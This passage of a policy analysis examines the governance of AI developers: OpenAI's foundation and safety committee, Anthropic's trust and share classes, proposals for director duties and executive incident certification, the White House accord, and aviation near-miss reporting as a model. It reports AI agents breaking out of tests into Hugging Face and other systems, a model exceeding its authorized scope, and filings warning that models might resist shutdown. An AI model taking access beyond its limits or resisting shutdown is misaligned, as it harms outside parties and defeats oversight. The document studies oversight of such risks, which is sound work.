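The foundation's independence is also doubtful, because nearly the same people sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by legal and AI policy advocates who opposed the original restructuring, reports that Kolter is the only foundation director who doesn't also sit on the PBC's board. A foundation board deciding whether to remove a PBC director would therefore consist mostly of that director and their PBC colleagues. The terms require at least one more foundation-only director by late October 2026, but OpenAI had not named one as of September. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

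Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to do so in 2023, but failed. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain judged the final deal contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

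### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC) whose stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. As at any PBC, its directors weigh that purpose against other interests.

Anthropic's structure is unusual in including a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company would have to notify them before certain actions that could significantly change it or its business. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would grow as the trust gained power.

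At the end of 2023, the trust elected one of five directors. It now has the right to elect four of seven, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust kept this increased power when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, though investors might have been expected to resist it. Anthropic (2026) reports that it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion.

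Before the sale, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document in which a company going public tells investors about its business and risks. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describe five classes of stock in the filing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
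| F | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a narrow set of matters |
| N | Mostly strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | No vote unless the law requires one |

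The founders hold a single Class F share and decide by majority vote how to use it. The trust can replace most of the board, but the founders can choose the other directors and decide most stockholder votes. Delaware law generally requires both the board and the stockholders to approve a merger or a charter change, so the founders and the directors the trust elects could presumably each block either.

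The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees would do this through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the people who work at Anthropic could override the trust much as OpenAI's staff overrode its board in 2023, but with a formal vote.

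Founder control can end if fewer than three founders remain in their holding company for 90 consecutive days. This starts a 450-day transition, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. The board then divides into three groups whose members serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

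An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, two weeks after Altman's removal and return, that the trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, or any other employee. The trust can only elect directors who might do so. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic as it designed the trust, said that the company wanted stability but that she could still imagine a similar crisis there.

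The trust is meant to keep Anthropic's directors independent of commercial pressure, but it has also helped a manager take part in nominating them. Its power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempt such companies from having to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, a seat on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members as of October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

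Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. A trustee without special knowledge of AI could still ask directors why a break-in went unnoticed for months, but might not be able to tell whether the answer made sense.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for safety decisions than Anthropic, but less separation between the people who apply the rule and those who check them. Anthropic's trustees have no money at stake, but the directors they elect may still weigh stockholders' returns against safety.

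Anthropic's stock market listing made it easier for shareholders to sue if the board fails to balance their interests with the public's. The PBC statute sets a lower ownership threshold for such suits at listed companies, so holders of about 24,000 Anthropic shares, worth $2 million at the offering price, can now bring one.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's S-1 uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times. The company also tells investors it cannot assure them that it will achieve that purpose, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out. The mission may also cost investors money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a warning about decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the company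 might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit.

Nearly a third of Anthropic's IPO filing describes risks. The company writes that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist being shut down or gain access to other people's systems. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, argues in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the danger becomes a question of governance because the company is asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's abilities could outpace safety.

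These passages help directors who want to put safety first, since a stockholder who bought shares after such a warning can hardly claim surprise when the company delays a model. But they do not commit the directors to anything. A company going public lists risks partly to protect itself from investors' lawsuits, and Anthropic has warned investors both that it may sacrifice profit for its mission and that it may fail in that mission.

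The filing has less detail on how much Anthropic spends on safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* found no figure for this spending in an early version of the filing. Anthropic had said separately that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research during a sample week in July.

According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could pay for a while without growing. But Anthropic owes much of the computing bill whether or not it uses the computers, and a long pause would cut the revenue that has to cover it. Trustees who own no shares would not bear that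 loss, but the directors they elect have to keep the company solvent.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have nothing comparable. Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are ordinary corporations. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, so they are well protected from other investors, but they have no legal duty to use that protection for the public's benefit.

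Meta's record suggests that protecting founders from stockholders does not always benefit the public. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. The Straits Times reports that it had spent years resisting activist stockholders who tried to raise the issue at annual meetings. Because of the founder's votes, Meta could disregard their requests for more attention to harm. Anthropic's founders have similar protection on general matters, although the trust can replace most of the board.

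xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had given up that status by May 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI and sold shares to the public in June 2026. A public benefit duty at xAI would therefore do little even if the company adopted one again, because its parent would control the votes and be the stockholder with the right to sue.

### What the structures did in 2026

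The best evidence that any of these bodies has changed a decision is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and funded it in its early years, claimed that they had abandoned the company's charitable purpose. Kolter said that the safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain reports that he also said nobody had pushed back.

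This is sworn testimony, so it deserves more weight than a company blog post, though Kolter was describing his own committee. In the passages quoted, he did not say which models were delayed or for how long. Some of the delays may predate the 2025 restructuring, since the committee already had approval power before then. All of them came before the Hugging Face breach, so they are not evidence of how the committee responded to the summer's accidents.

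The evidence on this point is thin. On June 27, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to the cybersecurity test that would lead to the breach, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The company resumed testing on July 7, after the agents had crashed an internal service. The monitors that OpenAI uses to read models' reasoning were not running on those tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the safety committee about any of this beforehand. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation afterwards.

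The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. This rating goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The breach shows that people at OpenAI judged a risk badly, but not that its directors improperly considered stockholders' interests, or that the question ever reached them. Only the boards' records could show that. OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety and security issue, so it is unclear whether the rule applied to a staff decision to restart a test.

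The table covers the decisions for which the public record gives some account.

| Decision | Explanation given | Evidence that a trust, foundation or committee affected it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delayed two models, dates unknown | The safety committee formally requested it | Testimony under oath by the committee's chair |
| OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 | Staff had repaired the service that the agents crashed | None public |
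| OpenAI paused some training and testing in August | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities | None public |
| OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion about 26 days after finding it | It wanted to finish its investigation | None public |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests | None public |
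| Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February | A pause would make less sense without a lead over competitors | None public |
| Anthropic paused its riskier training environments in August | It was improving security and alignment after its own incidents | None public |

The explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarized in September. OpenAI's safety committee has the power to require the company to shelve a model, and it may have done so here. Managers could also have made the decision, out of concern for safety or because another public accident would have been expensive. A company under investigation by several governments has plenty of reasons to hold back a model that exceeds its instructions, most of which would apply equally at an ordinary corporation.

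The timing of disclosures doesn't follow the companies' legal forms either. Meta and Google's parent company are both ordinary corporations, but only Meta announced its own case. Of the two PBCs, Anthropic publicly disclosed its first break-ins within days, while OpenAI, which has the strictest rule on safety, took nearly four weeks to notify Australia. The cases are too few and too different to show that legal form makes no difference, but they suggest that other factors, such as who else already knows about an incident, can easily outweigh it.

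The safety committee may also lack the means to follow what happens inside OpenAI. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, though the foundation has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". A committee that meets before a release can question the evidence managers present, but the accidents of 2026 happened between releases, in test runs that nobody was watching closely. A committee without staff would have had to rely on managers to notice them first.

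### Drift toward profit, and the companies' reply

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that structures like these do not reliably stop a company with a public purpose from gradually putting profit first. This can happen even if nobody abandons the mission, because the company needs money and skilled people, and those who supply them gain influence that doesn't appear in the charter.

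OpenAI's history fits this account well. It began as a charity, added a business with capped returns, lost a confrontation with its staff and then removed the cap. Its internal rules may be moving in the same direction. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's existing policy for deciding when a model is safe enough. The older policy covers models in internal use, while the newer one mostly covers models that OpenAI releases. Both are in force, but only breaches of the newer one can bring legal penalties in California.

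Anthropic changed course more openly. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Outsiders could have held Anthropic to the original pledge. Without it, the company's decision to pause some work in August was entirely voluntary.

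The companies can reasonably answer part of this criticism by arguing that a charity that controls a poor company has little influence over AI, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has a stake worth close to $200 billion and a say over one of the leading developers. Jennings made a similar case when she approved the restructuring, calling OpenAI's commitments a way to keep it innovative while "reinforcing guardrails". Drift can also be reversed, as it was when the attorneys general stopped OpenAI from ending the nonprofit's control. Their success depended on charity law, though, and Anthropic has never been a charity.

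In its own defense, Anthropic points to who holds power. It describes its founders in the S-1 as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Giving them a majority of votes on general matters keeps impatient investors from taking over. This should help if investors are the main danger, but it does less to guard against the founders' own mistakes or a belief they share with their investors, such as the belief that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to do any good.

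That belief is now central to the company's plans. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1, Anthropic maintains that it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it will not slow development unilaterally. The serious argument for this position is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world may be no safer and the careful developer will have less influence over what follows. A director with no interest in profit could accept this argument, so a rule against considering profit would not settle whether the company should slow down. But the argument is also very convenient for a company with $895 billion of commitments, and it can justify continuing after almost any accident that rivals might also have.

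The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company uses to explain its mission, promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI's memorandum with California requires its public benefit corporation to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain found little public indication of how OpenAI now regards the promise, and has asked the company to explain in its first annual mission report what it has done to prepare to keep it.

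## Proposals for stronger duties on directors and executives

Most of the public duties at OpenAI and Anthropic exist because the company offered them or an attorney general negotiated for them. Several proposals would make such duties compulsory or strengthen them by changing what directors owe the public, who can enforce those duties, who sits on the board, or which executive is personally accountable for a failure.

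### A public-benefit duty in federal law

The closest precedent, Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (U.S. Senate, 2024), is not about AI. The bill would require companies with more than $1 billion in annual gross receipts to obtain a charter from a new office in the Department of Commerce, in addition to their state incorporation. A company that missed the deadline would lose its corporate status under federal law until it obtained a charter. The charter would commit the company to a "general public benefit", which the bill defines as a material positive impact on society from the company's business as a whole. Directors would have to seek that benefit and balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects.

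Senator Warren's office says the approach derives from the benefit corporation, and the duty is close to the one Delaware places on such companies. The main difference is that a company could not opt out the way xAI did when it gave up its benefit status. SpaceX, xAI's parent, would also owe the duty.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of the bill, cites an estimate that it would cover 3,500 companies, very few of which train frontier models. A version for AI developers could replace the revenue threshold with a computing threshold, which would also cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that rules should apply to companies rather than to particular models, because developers now update their models almost weekly. Company-level rules can also cover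 models in internal use, where nearly all of the known accidents of 2026 began.

The bill's weakest point is the phrase "taken as a whole". A developer whose agents broke into three companies could reply that its models also help discover drugs, and nobody could prove that their overall effect was negative. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, the directors could release the model immediately and point to everyone who would benefit from having it sooner.

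A statute could set a firmer test by borrowing from negligence law, in which American judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under this test, the directors in the example would have had to choose the delay, because it cost $300 million and prevented an expected $500 million of damage. But that result depends on the staff's estimate that an accident had a 5% chance of happening. If the chance were below 3%, the expected damage would be less than $300 million and the directors could release the model. Probably no one can estimate the odds of an AI accident to within two percentage points, and the people making the estimate would work for the company.

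### Who could enforce the duty

California's agreement with OpenAI lets an attorney general go to court on the public's behalf, but it rests on charity law. A statute could give attorneys general the same power over every frontier developer. They would still need to find out about violations, and the OpenAI agreement doesn't require incident reports.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein discuss a federal charter for AI developers. The regulator that granted it could impose requirements on a company's governance, monitor the company, and revoke the charter if the company behaved unsafely enough. Warren's bill has a similar penalty for repeated and egregious illegal conduct, according to the American Booksellers Association. Revocation is drastic, and a regulator would hesitate to use it against a company whose models many businesses rely on, so it would need fines and orders for ordinary cases. The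 regulator would also need some independence from politicians. Under Warren's bill, the president could remove the head of the charter office before the four-year term ends.

A narrower approach is to enforce the promises that developers already make. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, wants the federal government to hold every covered developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. An official can check whether a company ran the tests in its framework much more easily than whether the company benefited society. The proposal's weakness is that it depends on who writes the standards, which will change little if they merely repeat what companies do now. But enforcement without a written standard is worse, and ARI complains that the Trump administration already regularly blocks model releases "based on unspecified criteria".

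Ball would leave the checking to private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that joined and met the body's standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball wants several bodies to compete, which creates a risk that developers will pick the most lenient, though he includes safeguards against this. The protection also has little to do with the accidents of 2026, in which the developers' own tests went wrong without any customer misuse. A developer might still join for the protection, and the body could then examine its testing.

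### Seats and vetoes for the public

McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators could appoint one or a few directors at an AI company, but not a majority, or send observers to its board. The appointees would bring regulators information and have some say in decisions. A proposed "golden share", a special share with control rights, would do much the same for regulators of the largest banks. Employees or AI safety organizations, rather than regulators, could also choose directors.

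A single public director can lose every vote. The director would also normally have to keep the board's business confidential, so a statute would need to say what the director may tell the regulator. The director could act only on problems the board hears about, and the board may not have heard of any before the Hugging Face breach. Governments also have their own interests. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that governments could become the most dangerous actors in an arms race, in which case the public director might vote for faster AI development.

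The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, a set of recommendations to AI companies, would give a golden share to an outside organization committed to the company's values. The holder could stop specific violations of the mission without having to win a vote. However, someone would have to decide in advance which violations count, and the list could omit violations that nobody foresaw.

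*Shared Code* also recommends involving the public directly. A council of experts and ordinary people, with rotating membership, could consider a company's most contentious questions. It might hold a seat on the company's board or work under contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does for decisions about content. Its decisions could be binding or advisory. Separate "evaluation juries" of experts would score the severity of particular test results, and could have scored the three break-ins that Google chose not to announce.

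These bodies would see only what the company showed them, and a company that set one up voluntarily could ignore or abolish it. *Shared Code* acknowledges that giving employees more votes has limits, because they may lack the necessary information and a few of them may stand to make a great deal of money. OpenAI's employees had valuable stakes in the company when they forced its board to back down in 2023.

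### Making executives answer personally

The proposals so far leave it open which manager should have prevented an accident. Financial law has two working models for settling that.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company with publicly traded shares to sign a certificate with every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that it fairly presents the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, and state that they have evaluated them and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was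 willful. Many executives now have their subordinates sign similar statements first, which gives the subordinates a reason to pass on bad news.

Proving what an executive knew is difficult. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. In 2009 a judge in a shareholder civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

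The evidence on honesty in general is mixed. The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act, but did more to improve their figures through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a profit target. Congress changed the rules on auditing and internal controls at the same time, so nobody can say how much of either effect came from the signatures.

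The UK's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016, and Parliament later extended it to most other financial firms. Parliament created it after a commission on banking standards found that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. A regulator must approve each senior manager, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Ignorance is no defense if a reasonable person in that job would have found out.

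Most firms surveyed in a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regime's two regulators, said the regime had improved behavior. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator. Regulators have punished few senior managers under the regime, but one case closely resembles an AI accident. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank's supplier was ready. Anthropic similarly relied on a supplier, Irregular, for tests that it believed had no internet access.

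A certificate for AI incidents could combine the American signature with the British standard of reasonable steps. Each quarter, a developer's chief executive and the executive in charge of testing would certify that:

1. The company has searched the records of its training, testing and other internal use, including tests that contractors ran. The certificate would give the method and the share of records searched.
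2. The attached list includes every control incident and near miss they know of, whatever the company believes caused it.
3. The company has told the outsiders affected, with dates, or explains why it has not.
4. They have told the board and the outside auditor about every serious weakness they know of in the controls.
5. A named executive is responsible for each testing environment.

The search matters most because without it, Anthropic's executives could truthfully have signed in the spring of 2026 that they knew of no break-ins, since nobody had read the January transcripts. Google would have had to list its three cases even though it thought the safeguards had worked. At OpenAI, an executive preparing to sign at the end of June would have had reason to ask whether any agents had got onto the internet, and one team already knew that some had. If the answer never reached the executive,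 a prosecution for a false certificate would probably fail, but a regulator could still ask why the executive hadn't been told.

The proposal's main weakness is that executives who fear prison may discourage their staff from writing things down. The certificate therefore needs an outside check on the search, and employees must be able to contradict it safely. Certification would otherwise be largely familiar to most large developers, because Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are publicly traded and their executives already certify the accounts.

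### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the one-page accord. Each company promises internal controls during training and deployment, including controls to ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them. An independent committee of the board will receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

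Covering training was an improvement on rules that apply only from a product's release. But none of the four steps requires the company to tell the government or the people affected about an incident. Bad news would go to the directors, as it already should under Delaware law.

The accord is voluntary and has no statute or regulation behind it. It sets no penalties and assigns no agency to enforce it, and the signatories say only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. Trump called it "morally binding". It would also be hard to enforce as written. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that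 designed its controls to assess them, or keep the biggest risks out of the auditor's scope. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of audit and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points open.

A signatory that lied about its compliance would still run some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, and investors can sue over false statements. But because those laws apply to deception, a company that openly abandoned the accord would probably face only criticism.

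The administration has since tried to put the promises into practice. Trump set up Jay Clayton's task force on October 4 and gave it 120 days to report. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had formally adopted its charter. MeriTalk reports that Clayton told an interviewer the government must make sure the commitments turn into action.

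Members of the task force met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on dates, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. By December 31, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce how they will put controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The promise about directors is weaker because each company only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

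The deadlines at least let outsiders see whether a company has hired an auditor. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), relaying a Semafor report, still calls the accord "nonbinding", and each company will set its own minimum standards unless the signatories agree on common ones. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns, however, that competitors who meet to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. It adds that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development. To address this problem, Ball proposes that the government or a private governance body pass safety information between companies.

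### Whether courts can judge, and whether rivals gain

Critics of stronger duties argue that courts cannot judge what benefits humanity, and that a duty on one company lets another take the lead. The proposals differ in how well they withstand each objection.

| Proposal | Can a court or regulator judge compliance? | Does it avoid giving rivals the lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad public-benefit duty for all large developers | Hardly, beyond checking how the board decided | Within the US, but not abroad |
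| Safety frameworks with federal minimum standards | Yes | Within the US, but not abroad |
| Public director or golden share | It rarely has to, since the director or holder decides | Only if every developer must have one |
| Councils and juries that a company chooses to adopt | It rarely has to | No, if they delay releases |
| Executive certificate on incidents | Yes | Largely, because it takes little time |
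| White House accord | No | Partly, since six companies signed but any can leave |

The objection about courts is mostly right about the broad duty. Experts disagree about whether speed or caution serves the public better, as *Shared Code* acknowledges, and judges are not equipped to settle that disagreement. Defenders of the duty can point to charity law, under which courts have long decided whether a charity's money serves its purpose. But the attorneys general's review of OpenAI ended in negotiated terms, so it did not require a court to decide what benefits humanity. Judges are better at deciding narrower questions, such as whether directors asked for an estimate of the danger or whether an executive knew of a break-in when signing a certificate.

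Competition is the harder problem. One company's caution does little good if its competitors press ahead, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that ordinary for-profit companies can also probably raise more money and hire away talented engineers. Any company that adopts a duty voluntarily faces these problems. A federal law would remove the disadvantage among American developers, though it would not bind companies abroad. This may be partly why Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law, as ARI notes.

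How much this matters depends on what a company would have to give up to meet the duty. A developer could lose its lead through a three-month delay, but not by reading its own logs. Anthropic's first search of its logs found three break-ins in about a day.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein would also compensate companies for better governance with government contracts, access to publicly held intellectual property or lighter regulation. Lighter regulation looks risky after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Just before the break-in, OpenAI had the strictest rule on safety decisions of any large developer, so it would have been an obvious candidate for less frequent checks on its testing.

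Legislators have so far preferred modest rules. Warren introduced her bill in December 2024, weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis of AI legislation up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had gained little support, while those that resembled existing industry practice had become law. On that record, a certificate like the one executives already sign for their companies' accounts has better prospects than a federal charter.

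## Accident and near-miss reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud and turbulence. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was 44 miles away and gave no minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean that the plane could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude shown in the side view on his chart. On the way down, he noticed that the chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet until about 18 miles from the airport, but he decided that the clearance had lifted this restriction. The plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from Dulles, and all 92 people on board died.

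Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). The crew reported it through United's new program, which let pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. United then warned its pilots to check the other altitudes on the chart before descending, but TWA's pilots never got the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US civil aviation and runs air traffic control, accepts in *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* that distributing the warning more widely might have prevented the crash.

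But the FAA had also received warnings and done little about them. United had contacted the FAA's control tower at Dulles and understood that controllers would wait to give this clearance until a flight was about 30 miles out, but Flight 514 received it at 44 miles. TWA itself had written to the FAA in July 1970 to say that approach clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. The official findings on the crash listed the FAA's failure to clear up the confusion as a contributing factor.

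Witnesses at the public hearing said that pilots and controllers kept hazards to themselves because they feared punishment. The FAA announced a voluntary reporting program in the spring of 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA, which also does aviation research. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

### Three separate channels

ASRS works alongside two other channels, both run by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and is independent of the FAA.

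| Channel | Who starts it | What it covers | Deadline | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory notice to the NTSB | The aircraft's operator, usually an airline | Accidents, listed serious incidents and overdue aircraft | Immediately | Preserved evidence and a chance to investigate |
| Voluntary report to ASRS | Anyone | Any hazard or mistake short of an accident or crime | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties | Anonymous reports, alerts and research |
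| NTSB investigation | The NTSB | Accidents, and incidents it chooses to examine | None | A probable cause and safety recommendations |

The mandatory reporting rules are in Part 830 of the federal transportation regulations (eCFR, *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft*). An accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft is substantially damaged. Certain incidents must also be reported, including a fire in flight, a failure of the flight controls, the loss of more than half the cockpit displays, and a landing on a taxiway.

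The operator only has to include basic facts in the first notice, as far as it has them. It must file a written report within 10 days of an accident, but after an incident only if the NTSB asks for one. Meanwhile, it must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders, and its internal documents about the event.

Most of these triggers are things people can observe without knowing the cause. An airline must report a landing on a taxiway even if it believes every system worked as designed. Google reasoned the other way about Gemini's break-ins. But a list leaves things out. Part 830 still has no entry for a plane that descends too early without hitting the ground, so United's near miss would probably not require notice today. A pilot could, however, report it to ASRS.

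### From a pilot's report to a safety alert

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how a pilot who repeated the United crew's mistake and landed safely would report it. The pilot would describe the descent on a paper or online form and put their name and contact details on a separate identification strip.

NASA first checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes, with the names still attached, to the Justice Department and the FAA, and does the same with reports of accidents, which go to the NTSB and the FAA. This report concerns neither, so an analyst can use the strip to contact the pilot with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the pilot as a receipt, and keeps no copy. The analyst deletes anything else that could identify the pilot or other people in the report.

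If the analyst sees an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can correct it, though it can't order them to act. In this case, the alert might go to the FAA office that manages the approach and the company that prints the chart. Alerts in 1996 covered an ambiguous taxiway sign at an airport in Louisiana and unnecessary ground warnings near an airport in California. NASA can also publish the pilot's story in its monthly newsletter so that crews at other airlines learn about the mistake, as TWA's crews had needed to.

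NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) says that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. ASRS has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Airline and air taxi pilots sent more than half of that month's reports, and mechanics sent 260. In March 1996, ASRS received 2,568 reports. The monthly count depends partly on traffic, trust and how easy the form is to file, so its growth doesn't mean that flying has become more dangerous.

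Fewer than 20% of reports enter the ASRS database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Most reports probably describe something the analysts have seen many times, but someone still has to read them all to find the few that matter. A similar system for AI would need staff who could recognize a new kind of failure among many familiar ones.

### Protection from penalties, and why NASA receives the reports

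The FAA may not use an ASRS report to punish anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. It may still learn about the same event from another source, such as radar data, and find that the pilot broke a rule. It will then impose no fine or license suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
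- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the deadline. The pilot avoids the penalty, but the finding of a violation can stand and may stay on the pilot's record.

Rules that limit penalties for people who report promptly and in good faith are called safe harbors. The public loses little from this one, because it mostly covers honest mistakes that the FAA might never have heard about. It excludes accidents, which would usually come to light anyway. The short deadline also makes pilots report before they know whether anyone else noticed.

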